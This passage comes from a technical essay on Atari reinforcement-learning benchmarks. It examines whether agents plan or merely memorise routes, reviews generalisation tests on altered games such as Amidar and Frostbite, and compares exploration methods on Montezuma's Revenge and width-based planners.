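| t+7 | An enemy blocks the way | Retreat to the left |
| t+7 to t+12 | The enemy is still close | Commit for shorter stretches |
| t+14 | The enemy has turned off and the path is clear | Head right again |

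With each action held for four frames, the 14 steps take 56 frames, or just under a second.

The picture is better evidence than a saliency map because STRAW takes its actions from the plan shown. A reader can see that the agent was about to go right and then changed course. The shorter commitments also make sense, since the agent needs to look more often when an enemy is near.

The timing is harder to interpret, because STRAW doesn't process the screen while it is committed to a plan. The enemy's approach can't have triggered the replanning at t+7, since an earlier update had already set the chance of replanning at that step. The agent may have learned that this was a good time to replan, or the timing may have been luck.

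It is also unclear whether STRAW resumed its old plan. New plans are added to old ones, so some of the original preference for going right could have survived the retreat. But a reactive policy that goes right when the way is clear and left when it is blocked would make the same moves. Erasing the plan at t+13 would help to distinguish these explanations, because an agent that still went right would be working from the screen and wouldn't need a stored plan. Vezhnevets and colleagues did not report such a test, or say how often the agent dodged enemies like this.

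### A route learned by heart

The agent could also have memorised the route. Because the emulator was still deterministic in 2016, an agent that repeated the same moves in Amidar would meet the enemies in the same places at the same times. It could learn to go right, back off for half a second and go right again without reacting to the enemy, and on film this would look like a well-judged dodge.

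STRAW is unlikely to have memorised a whole game this way, because it samples its actions from probabilities and would sometimes depart from the sequence. Memorisation is still a serious possibility for game-playing programs in general, as the Brute showed.

The Brute identifies each situation by the full history of actions and screens that led to it, and stores these histories in a tree. In a deterministic game, trying an action once in a given situation is enough to learn exactly what it does there. The program works backwards through the tree to find the best sequence of actions to repeat. In an earlier test that Machado and colleagues cite, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

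Their own comparison gave each method 50 million frames, with and without sticky actions. Besides the Brute and DQN, it included a simpler learner that used hand-designed image features. Amidar was not among the five games, four of which appear here:

| Game | Brute | Brute, sticky | Simple learner | Simple learner, sticky | DQN | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
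| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |

In Asterix, the Brute fell from first place to a distant last. DQN lost at most 11% of its score in any of these games, so it can't have depended on exact sequences of joystick moves.

Sticky actions disrupt a memorised sequence because each change of action has only a 75% chance of taking effect on the intended frame. A 20-turn route through Amidar would therefore have a 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, chance of starting every turn on time. Some late turns would do no harm, but others could make the player miss a junction or meet an enemy it should have passed.

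Researchers had tried other remedies, including starting each game with a random number of idle steps or from a position taken from human play. Machado and colleagues point out that the game remains deterministic after such a start, so methods like the Brute still do well. MuZero's high score in Ms. Pac-Man from human starting positions therefore rules out a single memorised opening, but not memorised sequences in general.

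Sticky actions don't prevent another kind of memorisation, in which an agent might learn what to do on each familiar screen along one good route. A turn that comes a frame late hardly changes the screen, so the agent can correct itself and carry on. Researchers have to change the game to find out whether the agent can do more than follow that route.

### Changing what the agent sees

*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) offers a way to organise such tests, using a custom Amidar simulator with adjustable settings. It divides the states of a game into three groups:

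- On-policy states come up when the agent plays as usual, such as a half-covered grid on its normal route.
- Off-policy states can occur in the game, but the agent's own play doesn't lead to them. An example is the same grid with the other half covered.
- Unreachable states cannot result from any sequence of moves, although the rules still determine what would happen next. A simulator could create one by putting an enemy on a line that it never patrols.

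An agent that has only memorised its own route should do well on the first group and badly on the others. Toybox, the software used for the tunnel tests in Breakout, gives researchers the same kind of control.

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, used a different method on many more games. Their software, HackAtari, overwrites the memory of the original game while it runs. They tested agents on 17 games with one to four changes each, most of them meant to make the game easier or leave its difficulty the same. The agents had trained only on the ordinary games, with sticky actions. They also had 128 people each play an original game and then one altered version of it, across 15 games.

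Two of the changes affect Amidar. One turns the player's character into a paint roller, and the other turns all the enemies into pigs. The table includes IMPALA, which learns from many copies of a game at once, and two later versions of DQN, i-DQN and M-DQN. It also includes a PPO agent that receives plain masks showing where objects are instead of the usual image.

| Player | Original | Paint-roller player | Pig enemies |
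|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 867 | 71 | 480 |
| M-DQN | 1,481 | 160 | 708 |
| i-DQN | 666 | 529 | 70 |
| IMPALA | 1,215 | 205 | 1,122 |
| PPO | 1,052 | 271 | 1,313 |
| PPO with plain masks | 525 | 535 | 513 |
| People | 115 | 360 | – |

The agent with plain masks scored about the same in all three versions, which suggests that the changes mostly affected the game's appearance. If so, a memorised sequence of joystick moves would have worked as well as before. The other agents' scores dropped sharply, which shows that they were using the screen but that their decisions depended on details irrelevant to the best route.

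The agents also depended on different details. The new player character lowered DQN's score by 92% and i-DQN's by only 21%, while the pigs lowered i-DQN's score far more. PPO scored somewhat higher with the pigs. People's average rose with the paint roller, but their scores varied too much to show that the change helped.

None of this shows whether the agents could look ahead. An agent might predict enemies' movements well but still fail because it no longer recognises its own character.

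### Frostbite with the floes standing still

Blüml and colleagues altered Frostbite so that the ice floes line up and stay still. The player no longer has to time each jump, but still has to visit the rows in a sensible order, finish the igloo and walk to the door. The comparison also includes C51, a version of DQN that predicts a range of possible returns, and a PPO agent that sees the image with the background masked out.

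| Player | Moving floes | Static, aligned floes |
|---|---|---|
| M-DQN | 8,349 | 28 |
| i-DQN | 6,198 | 0 |
| DQN | 5,431 | 198 |
| C51 | 5,165 | 22 |
| PPO | 301 | 9 |
| PPO with plain masks | 290 | 4 |
| IMPALA | 281 | 0 |
| PPO with background masked | 278 | 11 |
| Random play | 71 | 8 |
| People | 1,373 | 7,540 |

People's scores varied widely, but even the low end of the 95% confidence interval for their average on the altered games, 1,369 points, is far above every agent's score.

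The drop from about 300 points to about 10 for PPO and IMPALA is less informative than the drop for M-DQN. An agent can score near 300 without ever entering the igloo, so PPO and IMPALA had shown little sign of having learned to use it. M-DQN's 8,349 points correspond to about six completed levels if fish are ignored. When the floes stopped, it scored 28, which is fewer than three landings on white ice.

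Building six igloos in a row looks like the "temporally extended plan" that Lake and colleagues thought Frostbite required, but M-DQN scored zero when the floes stood still, even though this made the jumps easier. The agents may have learned to jump when a floe reached a certain position relative to Bailey. If the floes didn't move, that cue might never appear, and Bailey would wait on the shore until he froze. The scores can't confirm this, because an agent that jumps straight into the water also gets zero.

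The new sprites in Amidar didn't affect the PPO agent with plain masks, but the agent failed in Frostbite, so hiding the details of objects doesn't help when their arrangement and movement change.

Pong shows more clearly what an agent can learn instead of the intended skill. The computer opponent moves its paddle up and down with the ball, so an agent can estimate the ball's height from the paddle's position. Blüml and colleagues froze the opponent after each of its shots until the player hit the ball back. DQN's average score fell from 19 to −15 (the worst possible is −21) and PPO's from 18 to −15, while IMPALA's fell only from 9 to 6. Many of the agents had evidently relied on the opponent's paddle to predict where the ball would go.

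The altered Ms. Pac-Man is closest to a test of memorised routes, because it keeps the ghosts and the rules but changes the maze. DQN's score fell from 4,232 points to 602, and PPO's from 7,225 to 357. People's scores also fell, from 997 to 674. Blüml and colleagues suggested that the players were tired, or that they had learned safe paths that didn't exist in the new maze. If the second explanation is right, people memorise routes too. However, they kept about two-thirds of their score, while PPO kept 5%.

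### Games that researchers can rewrite

HackAtari can only change what the game keeps in RAM. In Kangaroo, it can remove the monkeys but can't move the ladders. The newer JAXtari avoids this limit by providing rewritten versions of 45 games, in which researchers can edit the rules directly to move objects, change how enemies behave or alter what earns points.

The JAXtari team trained PPO agents on 15 unmodified games and tested them on altered versions without further training. They measured the change in score after subtracting what random play earns in each version:

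change = [(altered score − random) − (original score − random)] / |original score − random|

A value of 0 means no change, and −100% means the agent has dropped to random play. On this measure, the PPO agent of Blüml and colleagues lost 74% in Amidar with the paint roller and 99% in Frostbite with static floes. *JAXtari* also reports losses for most of its modifications, including some that make the game easier.

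JAXtari's version of Frostbite includes static, aligned ice and an igloo on the left side of the screen. Moving the igloo could reveal whether an agent heads for the door itself or for its usual position, since the two behaviours look the same in the ordinary game. JAXtari also includes Amidar, but so far without modifications.

The new games closely imitate the originals but may still differ slightly in timing or collisions. The team trained its agents without sticky actions, although games began after a random number of idle steps, so some of the losses could come from memorised sequences. That explanation is less likely for the agents that Blüml and colleagues tested.

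### What a fair test would need

An obvious objection to these results is that nobody trained the agents on altered games. In ordinary Pong, the position of the opponent's paddle nearly always indicates where the ball is, so an agent that tracks the paddle wins, and nothing in its training favours tracking the ball instead.

The comparison with people is also uneven. Participants practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 and then spent 15 minutes on the altered version, with a bonus for high scores. They could keep learning throughout, while the agents' networks stayed fixed. The altered game always came last, so practice alone could have raised people's scores on it.

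Some changes that make a game easier also remove rewards. When Blüml and colleagues took the monkeys and coconuts out of Kangaroo, PPO's score fell from 13,525 points to zero. Punching monkeys earns points, and the trained agents had concentrated on fighting instead of rescuing the baby kangaroo. They had learned the intended task poorly, but the change also removed the rewards they had learned to collect. For this reason, *JAXtari* recommends reporting changes to appearance, movement and rewards separately.

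The reply is a good defence of the agents' ability to learn, because these tests don't rule out that a network that has seen only one kind of Frostbite could do well on static floes after a little practice. It is a weaker defence of the claim that a high score shows understanding or foresight, because nobody could have predicted from M-DQN's score in the ordinary game that it would fail when the floes stopped.

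A fairer test would train agents on varied versions of the game. JAXtari makes this practical because a PPO agent can play 100 million steps from images in about half an hour on one graphics processor. In Amidar, researchers could train an agent with sticky actions on thousands of random grids and enemy patrols, then test it on held-out grids. The agent would be used to new layouts, so a failure would be harder to blame on an unfamiliar screen.

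The test could use pairs of positions. In both, the player can go right, along a line with many points that takes 12 decisions to cross, or left, along a safe line with fewer points. In one position, a distant enemy will turn away before the player reaches the far end, so the agent should go right. In the other, the enemy will turn in and block the exit, so the agent should go left. An agent that always chooses the line with more points gets one position in each pair right, so a pair should count as a success only if both answers are correct. Random guessing would get both right in a quarter of pairs.

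Researchers could then lengthen the line to 24 or 48 decisions and see when the agent stops avoiding the trap. They could also repeat each pair with different sprites. If the agent's choices changed, its mistakes might come from misreading the screen, even if it could predict the enemy's route.

Even a perfect result wouldn't show that the agent was planning as it played, because a network can learn during training which moves lead to traps. To check, researchers could test MuZero on the same positions with and without its search, or STRAW with and without its old plan erased before every decision. If the choices stayed the same, the agent didn't need search or a stored plan to avoid the trap. If it avoided distant traps only with its planning intact, that would be direct evidence that planning during play helped.

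## Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Pitfall!: when the first reward is far away

An agent playing Ms. Pac-Man, Amidar or Frostbite starts scoring within seconds, so it always has something to learn from, but it can play Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye or Pitfall! for hundreds of hours and earn almost nothing. These last three games resemble the courier's row of twenty rooms, where the only difficulty was reaching the prize for the first time.

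### Seventy correct decisions, then six hundred

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player guides an explorer, Panama Joe, through a pyramid of rooms full of traps. In the first room, Joe has to climb ladders, dodge a creature, pick up a key and go back to open one of two doors. According to Lintunen and Machado, reaching the key takes about 70 decisions. In Private Eye, the player is a detective, and reaching the gun he needs for his case takes about 600 decisions in the correct order.

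If each decision has probability p of being acceptable, the chance of making n acceptable decisions in a row is pⁿ. A training run of 200 million frames contains 50 million decisions when each action is repeated for four frames. The figures in the table are based on the assumptions that the agent uses all 50 million decisions for new attempts and that one unacceptable decision ruins an attempt.

| Goal | Decisions | Attempts in one training run | Chance per attempt if half of all actions are acceptable | Acceptable share needed for one expected success |
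|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key in Montezuma's Revenge | 70 | 714,000 | 1 in 10²¹ | 82% |
| Gun in Private Eye | 600 | 83,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸⁰ | 98% |

The real games are more forgiving, because Joe can often take a wrong step and recover. Random exploration does occasionally earn points in Montezuma's Revenge, but in one 2016 experiment DQN scored far too rarely to learn from it, averaging 0.02 points per game after 200 million frames.

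A distant reward is also a problem after the agent has found it once. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 70 decisions away keeps 49% of its value, while one 600 decisions away keeps 0.2%, so the agent would have little reason to seek the more distant one again.

Finishing the first level of Montezuma's Revenge requires planning. According to Lintunen and Machado, the player has to collect at least three of the four keys and keep two of them until the third-to-last room, so a player who opens every door as soon as possible will run out of keys. Most agents never get far enough to face this problem.

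### Sorting games by how hard they are to explore

*Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) sorts the Atari games by this kind of difficulty. It calls a game easy if local exploration, such as epsilon-greedy, is enough to find a high-scoring policy, and hard if it isn't. It divides the easy games by whether the agent can get a high score without playing as intended, and the hard games by whether rewards are dense or sparse.

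| Exploration | Subgroup | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | No such shortcut | Asterix, Boxing, Crazy Climber, Skiing |
| Easy | High score without the intended goal | Beam Rider, Kangaroo, Road Runner, Seaquest |
| Hard | Dense reward | Alien, Amidar, Frostbite, Hero, Ms. Pac-Man, Q-bert |
| Hard | Sparse reward | Freeway, Gravitar, Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall!, Private Eye, Solaris, Venture |

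Six of the seven games that the STRAW team chose for planning and exploration are in the dense-reward group. The seventh, Crazy Climber, counts as easy. The experiment included no game with sparse rewards, so its results don't show whether committing to macro-actions helps an agent find a first reward.

Bellemare and colleagues called their sorting rough, and it depends partly on the agent. They put Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a busy road, in the sparse-reward group. In their tests, an A3C agent scored 0 on it after 200 million frames, while DQN scored 30.6, slightly above the human reference score of 29.6.

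### Paying the agent for unfamiliar screens

One remedy is to give the agent a bonus, on top of the game's score, for reaching situations it has rarely seen. In a small maze, a program can count its visits to each square and add a bonus that shrinks as the count grows. Counting screens this way fails on Atari games because almost every screen differs from all earlier ones by at least a few pixels, so the count is nearly always zero.

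Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with an estimate, which they called a pseudo-count. A simple model learns how probable each screen is, predicting every pixel of a shrunken grey image from its neighbours. Let ρ be the probability that the model gives a screen before training on it, and ρ′ the probability after training on it once. The pseudo-count is:

N = ρ × (1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

When the model only counts identical screens, the formula returns the true count. If 3 of the 100 screens so far were identical to this one, ρ is 3/100, ρ′ is 4/101 and N is exactly 3. The formula is more useful with a model that generalises. A new screen that looks like many old ones has a fairly high probability, and seeing it barely changes the model, so N is large. A screen from an unfamiliar room has a very low probability, which rises sharply after the model is updated, so N is close to zero.

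The agent then receives this bonus on top of the game's own reward:

bonus = 0.05 / √(N + 0.01)

The agent gets a bonus of 0.5 for a completely new screen, 0.05 for a screen with a pseudo-count of 1, and 0.005 for one with a pseudo-count of 100. In the courier's row of rooms, it would get a bonus for each new room, so it would no longer depend on reaching the twentieth by luck.

In Montezuma's Revenge, a version of DQN with the bonus had visited 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level after 50 million frames, compared with two for the same agent without it. The agent with the bonus averaged 2,461 points at that stage and 3,439 after 100 million frames.

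This result depended on both the bonus and a new training target that mixed the usual bootstrapped estimate with the total reward that actually followed. Without the new target, the bonus still made the agent explore far more, but the agent's value estimates soon deteriorated and its score fell, which shows that an agent can find distant rewards and still fail to learn from them.

Bellemare and colleagues also tested A3C with the bonus on 60 games, so the sorting can be checked against their scores. The runs used sticky actions.

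| Game | Group in the 2016 sorting | A3C | A3C with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | Hard, dense | 1,968 | 1,848 |
| Amidar | Hard, dense | 1,065 | 965 |
| Frostbite | Hard, dense | 290 | 507 |
| Hero | Hard, dense | 32,613 | 15,077 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Hard, dense | 2,163 | 2,381 |
| Q-bert | Hard, dense | 15,008 | 15,805 |
| Freeway | Hard, sparse | 0 | 27 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Hard, sparse | 0 | 143 |
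| Private Eye | Hard, sparse | 95 | 100 |
| Pitfall! | Hard, sparse | −9 | −156 |
| Kangaroo | Easy | 47 | 5,476 |

If exploration were what held agents back in the maze games, a bonus for new screens should have raised their scores. In Alien, Amidar, Ms. Pac-Man and Q-bert, the score changed by 10% or less in either direction, and in Hero it fell by more than half. Frostbite improved by three-quarters, but only to 507 points, well short of the 930 that two igloos are worth. The largest gain in the table was in Kangaroo, supposedly an easy game. These results suggest that the maze games have little in common with Montezuma's Revenge. They don't prove that the maze games are easy to explore, because a bonus for new screens is only one way to explore.

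A3C scored low in Montezuma's Revenge partly because its training treated each lost life as the end of an episode, which many researchers do because it helps in some games. When Bellemare and colleagues stopped doing this, its average score with the bonus rose from 143 to 1,127.

### Bonuses tuned on one game

Montezuma's Revenge became the standard test for new exploration bonuses, and successive papers reported record scores. Their agents also differed in networks, learning methods and training time, so it was hard to tell how much each bonus had contributed. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, tested several bonuses in the same Rainbow agent, with sticky actions and 200 million frames of training.

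The researchers compared pseudo-counts with two bonuses based on prediction error, ICM and RND. ICM rewards the agent when it fails to predict the result of its own action. RND trains a network to match the output of a second network with fixed random weights, and rewards the agent for the remaining error, which is large on unfamiliar screens. They also tested two methods without a bonus, epsilon-greedy exploration and NoisyNets, which adds learned noise to the agent's weights. They tuned each bonus on Montezuma's Revenge and used the same settings for the other games.

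On Montezuma's Revenge, epsilon-greedy did badly, and the original pseudo-counts did about as well as the newer bonuses, reaching 5,000 points. On the other hard games (Freeway, Gravitar, Solaris, Venture and Private Eye), the team saw no clear advantage for the bonuses over epsilon-greedy, which scored much higher than they did in Gravitar. A method's rank on Montezuma's Revenge did not predict its rank on other games.

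Pseudo-counts lowered scores in three of the four games that are easy to explore, Asterix, Beam Rider and Space Invaders, but not in Seaquest. RND and ICM only matched epsilon-greedy. Ali Taïga and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the agent maximising the game's points plus the bonus, instead of the points alone. Where points are plentiful, the bonus mostly distracts the agent.

One fair objection to this test is that a bonus tuned on Montezuma's Revenge may be too strong or too weak for other games. The team also left out some techniques that had been important to RND's best published results. But a method that needs new settings for every game is less useful as a general way to explore, and the earlier papers had offered general methods. The researchers conclude that much of the progress on the other hard games came from stronger learning methods, though people had credited it to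 better exploration. That explanation seems right to me as far as it goes.

### Returning to the frontier

Go-Explore, which Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues introduced in 2019, keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, returns to a promising one, and explores from there, without using an exploration bonus. In its original form, it returned by restoring a saved state of the emulator, so it never had to repeat the dangerous journey. A second stage trained a network to reproduce the best action sequences despite random disturbances.

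Fast progress in Montezuma's Revenge led forecasters to expect too much. In 2021 the forecasting site Metaculus asked what score the best machine learning model not augmented with knowledge of the game would reach by February 2023 (*What will the highest score of any ML model that is un-augmented*, 2021). The median forecast was 1.08 million points. The actual highest score was 43,791, still about nine times the human reference score of 4,753.

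DeepMind's Agent57 went back to bonuses in 2020, but learned how to weight them. It trains a family of policies, some seeking mostly novelty and others mostly points, and learns which to use in each game. It needed billions of frames to beat the human baseline on all 57 games. According to AI Impacts' *Atari early*, the human testers who set the baseline do not seem to have been top players, since a casual search finds higher scores online for some games.

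The Agent57 team also picked out ten games on which progress had been slowest and called them the challenging set. Six are in the sparse group of the 2016 sorting, but two others, Beam Rider and Skiing, are listed there as easy to explore. A game can be in the set because rewards are hard to find, or because it is hard to tell which earlier action earned them.

### How Wayfarer builds its own skills

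Lintunen and Machado tested Wayfarer on this set of games in 2026. Wayfarer learns its options without using the game's points, so it can start learning them before it has scored any.

The method looks for features of the game that change slowly as the agent plays. Suppose the courier wanders among four rooms in a row. A matrix called the graph Laplacian describes which rooms lead directly to which, and its smoothest non-constant feature gives the rooms these values:

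| | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 | Room 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | −0.65 | −0.27 | 0.27 | 0.65 |

Wayfarer trains one option to raise the feature and another to lower it. The first option receives a reward of 0.38 for moving from room 1 to room 2, then 0.54 and 0.38 for the next two moves. Moving back subtracts the same amount, so going back and forth adds no reward, and the option learns to cross all four rooms.

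Atari games have far too many situations for such a matrix. A neural network estimates the features instead by giving similar values to screens that occur close together in time while keeping the features different from one another. Wayfarer uses five features, which makes ten options.

A slowly changing feature may track something the agent doesn't control. In Freeway, the smoothest feature at first tracked the two slowest cars, and an option can't learn anything useful from being rewarded for the movement of traffic. Lintunen and Machado therefore also trained the same network to predict which action the agent had taken from a pair of screens. This favours information about what the agent controls, and the feature then tracked the chicken's height on the screen.

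A main network learns from the game's points and chooses among the 18 joystick actions and the ten options. Once chosen, an option has a 20% chance of ending at each decision, so it lasts five decisions on average. Wayfarer records the later moves of an option as ordinary actions, so the main network also learns to make them directly. In one run of Montezuma's Revenge, the agent strongly preferred options soon after it discovered a room and relied more on single actions as the room became familiar.

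In Private Eye, a single option found its way through streets, parks and secret passages for almost two minutes, and it reached the gun after only 6% of training. In Montezuma's Revenge, options that the agent had learned in the first room used ladders and ropes and avoided skulls in rooms it had never seen. These skills are impressive, but they are selected examples, which Lintunen and Machado call anecdotal. The researchers also kept the options from ending so that they could watch them. In ordinary play, the agent would have to choose the same option about 120 times, rather than once, to cover 600 decisions, though that is still much easier to learn than 600 separate moves.

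### What the options added

Wayfarer trained five times on each game, for 200 million frames, with the same settings throughout. The table gives average scores over the last tenth of training. IQN and C51 are both versions of DQN that predict a range of returns.

| Game | Human | Rainbow | IQN | Dreamer | Wayfarer | Wayfarer, human-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venture | 1,188 | 0 | 435 | 0 | 1,619 | 1.36 |
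| Pong | 14.6 | 21.0 | 20.6 | 20.4 | 20.1 | 1.16 |
| Freeway | 29.6 | 34.0 | 33.6 | 33.4 | 33.7 | 1.14 |
| Surround | 6.5 | 9.0 | 5.4 | 9.5 | 6.7 | 1.01 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 40 | 0 | 1,829 | 4,187 | 0.88 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 160 | 180 | 26,287 | 34,418 | 0.49 |
| Beam Rider | 16,927 | 16,930 | 18,829 | 35,640 | 5,077 | 0.28 |
| Solaris | 12,327 | 2,055 | 1,934 | 5,829 | 1,935 | 0.06 |
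| Pitfall! | 6,464 | 0 | −42 | −0.1 | −3 | 0.03 |
| Skiing | −4,337 | −14,730 | −15,883 | −29,961 | −29,709 | −0.99 |

The median of 0.69 is the midpoint between the scores for Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, and no game's score is close to it. Wayfarer did much worse than random play on Skiing, which lowers the mean from 0.71 to 0.54.

Wayfarer scores far higher than Rainbow and IQN in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The published scores for those two agents come from runs without sticky actions, which may have helped them. But the runs also used information about lost lives, which hurt A3C in Montezuma's Revenge in 2016. A better comparison for that game is the Rainbow agent with pseudo-counts that Ali Taïga and colleagues trained in 2019. It reached about 5,000 points with sticky actions and the same number of frames, so Wayfarer's score is not a record. Agent57 had also beaten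 the human baseline in Private Eye and Venture, though with far more training. Lintunen and Machado claim the best results on the set only among agents that learn from one copy of the game at a time.

To measure what the options contributed, Lintunen and Machado trained altered versions of the agent three times per game for 100 million frames. Across ten games, the full agent's median was 2.51 times that of a version without options, but its mean was only 1.21 times as high. The median of ten games depends on the two in the middle. If those were again Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where long exploration matters most, the 2.51 figure mainly reflects results in those two games.

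Another version used options only to explore, occasionally picking one at random, and never learned their value. It was competitive in the games that are hardest to explore but worse overall. This version also replaced noisy weights with epsilon-greedy exploration, so the overall gap doesn't show how much learning the options' values matters. When both versions used epsilon-greedy, learning those values helped only slightly. Lintunen and Machado suggest that epsilon-greedy forces the agent into long behaviours when it doesn't need them, which is much the same problem that blind commitment causes in Breakout.

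In Pitfall!, skills alone aren't enough to score well. A fifth of the way through training, Wayfarer had options that crossed a deadly puddle, jumped over holes and travelled underground, yet its average score never rose above zero. Random play loses 229 points in this game, so moving about lowers the score until the agent finds treasure. An agent can learn to avoid these losses by doing very little, and Rainbow's score of exactly zero looks like the result of that policy. In 2016, adding a reward for exploration lowered A3C's score, which also fits this explanation.

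Wayfarer may also have stopped improving too early. As its weights grew during training, each update changed the network less. With a correction for this, it averaged more than 7,000 points in Montezuma's Revenge on the same budget.

### Playing with knowledge of the game

These agents all started without any knowledge of what a key is for, but a general-purpose model starts with much broader knowledge. OpenAI's Astra model reportedly played Montezuma's Revenge through level 3 in 2026, pausing to reason as it went. Its first version came out in September that year, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

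Getting that far requires solving the problem of the keys more than once, well beyond collecting the first one. But a model trained on a large part of the internet has probably read about the game, and even if it hadn't, it would know that keys open doors. It therefore starts with some idea of how to reach the first reward, much as beginners in Frostbite did after reading the manual. The pauses also remove the time pressure, as they did for the models in AtariBench. The run is therefore evidence about carrying out a long plan with prior knowledge, but only weak evidence about finding rewards from scratch. Rearranging the rooms would help separate these two abilities.

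Montezuma's Revenge appears in a well-known forecasting question about general AI, Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). Among other things, the system has to learn the game from images and explore all 24 rooms with less than 100 hours of play. That is about 22 million frames, a ninth of Wayfarer's budget. Finishing a level isn't enough, because a player can do it after visiting only 15 rooms.

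## Measuring how far ahead a game requires an agent to look

Comparing how much foresight games require takes a common scale, ideally one that doesn't depend on which games look strategic. Saving keys in Montezuma's Revenge seems to need more foresight than returning the ball in Breakout, but judgements like this come from watching one game at a time.

### Labels that conflict

Published labels are a poor measure of how far ahead a game requires an agent to look. Vezhnevets and colleagues grouped Crazy Climber, in which the player climbs a skyscraper, with the planning games, while Bellemare and colleagues (2016) classed it as easy to explore. *TextAtari* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) turned 23 Atari games into text for language models to play and listed Breakout under puzzle and strategy games, alongside Montezuma's Revenge.

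| Game | STRAW experiment | Exploration sorting | TextAtari category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Reaction | Easy | Puzzle and strategy |
| Crazy Climber | Planning and exploration | Easy | – |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Planning and exploration | Hard, dense reward | Arcade classic |
| Montezuma's Revenge | – | Hard, sparse reward | Puzzle and strategy |

Some of these labels are compatible, because a game can be easy to explore and still reward planning. Others differ even though the researchers agree about what the game requires. Li and colleagues list "timing-sensitive paddle control" among the challenges of Breakout, which is close to what Vezhnevets and colleagues meant by reaction. Li and colleagues also call Ms. Pac-Man an arcade classic, but they list path planning among its challenges. None of these labels were based on measurements.

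One alternative is to run planning programs on many games and see where they do well. Rodriguez Torrado, Bontrager and colleagues (2018) chose the test games for *Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Video Game AI* partly this way. The eight games, taken from a collection of more than 160 simple arcade games outside the ALE, ranged from easy for planners (Aliens) to very difficult (Superman, where rescuing a person earns nothing until that person is safe).

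### Searching only where something is new

The ALE allows the same kind of test on Atari games, with the emulator as the planner's model. The main difficulty is the number of possible futures, which width-based planning reduces by discarding states that contain nothing new. *Width-based Lookaheads with Learnt Base Policies and Heuristics Over the Atari-2600 Benchmark* (O'Toole, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) credits Lipovetzky and colleagues with bringing the method to Atari in 2015, and reports that it outperformed both breadth-first search and UCT.

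The planner describes each state by a list of yes-or-no features, such as whether a certain pixel is a certain shade of grey. The simplest version, IW(1), keeps a state only if at least one feature is true for the first time in that search. With 1,000 features, it can keep at most 1,000 states, however many actions the game has. An exhaustive search with 18 actions passes that number at its third step (18³ = 5,832).

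Suppose the courier has to fetch a key from room 4 and bring it back to a door in room 1. The features are the room number and whether the courier has the key. On the way out, each room gives a new feature value, and so does picking up the key. When the courier goes back into room 3 with the key, both values have already appeared in the search, so IW(1) discards the state and never finds the way to the door.

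IW(2) also looks for new pairs of features. Room 3 and the key have not appeared together before, so the search continues. The width of a problem is roughly the number of facts the search has to consider together. *Is Policy Learning Overrated?* (Ayton and Asai, 2022) gives the formal definition and explains that the computation required grows exponentially with width. A list of 1,000 features contains 499,500 pairs. Even at width 1, breadth-first search is too slow to run in close to real time, so a later version, Rollout-IW, follows one line of play at a time until it reaches a state with nothing new.

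### Which games reward a planner

Ayton and Asai built a planner called Olive, which learns its features from the screens it has seen but doesn't learn a policy. It scored higher than Rollout-IW in 42 of 55 games and lower in 11. It beat DQN by 31 games to 17, although DQN had trained with 100 times as much experience. It also beat EfficientZero, an agent designed to learn from little experience, by 18 games to 7.

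Olive had the emulator as a perfect model while it played, whereas DQN had only the screen. A perfect model should help in almost any game, so these tallies don't show that most Atari games need lookahead. The games where the emulator helps most are more informative.

O'Toole and colleagues published scores that allow a rough answer. Their planners chose an action every 15 frames, or four times a second, and could simulate 100 steps before each choice. One, a form of Rollout-IW, did no learning. Another, N-CPL, added two learned networks, one to suggest actions and one to estimate the value of the positions where the search stopped. The table compares them with the 2016 experiment's LSTM, which learned to play without search.

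| Game | Search alone | Search with learned networks | LSTM without search | Search alone ÷ LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 15,698 | 18,285 | 4,135 | 3.8 |
| Alien | 4,365 | 6,943 | 2,917 | 1.5 |
| Amidar | 1,015 | 2,118 | 1,382 | 0.7 |
| Hero | 17,438 | 36,100 | 35,642 | 0.5 |
| Crazy Climber | 40,520 | 91,912 | 128,351 | 0.3 |
| Q-bert | 4,500 | 30,619 | 21,591 | 0.2 |
| Frostbite | 280 | 6,508 | 1,409 | 0.2 |
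| Breakout | 64 | 302 | 632 | 0.1 |

The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different settings. The LSTM figures come only from its best runs, and the planners' games stopped after five minutes. Still, the ratios differ by a factor of almost 40, which is too much for the settings alone to explain.

Search alone beat the LSTM only in Ms. Pac-Man and Alien. Both are maze games with pursuers, where a few seconds of search can reveal a trap. STRAW gained almost nothing in Alien in 2016, so searching through possible futures can evidently help in a game where committing to an action plan does not.

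STRAWe's largest advantage was in Frostbite, but search alone scored 280 there, about what an agent gets if it never enters the igloo. One likely reason is that points are available all over the ice, and a 100-step search rarely finds a way to both finish the igloo and walk to the door. Adding the learned networks raised the score to 6,508, perhaps because the value network had learned that a finished igloo is valuable.

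In Breakout, search alone scored 64. Choosing an action only four times a second must have made it harder to place the paddle, but N-CPL scored 302 at the same rate, so slow control can't fully explain the lower score.

### Distant rewards and large choices

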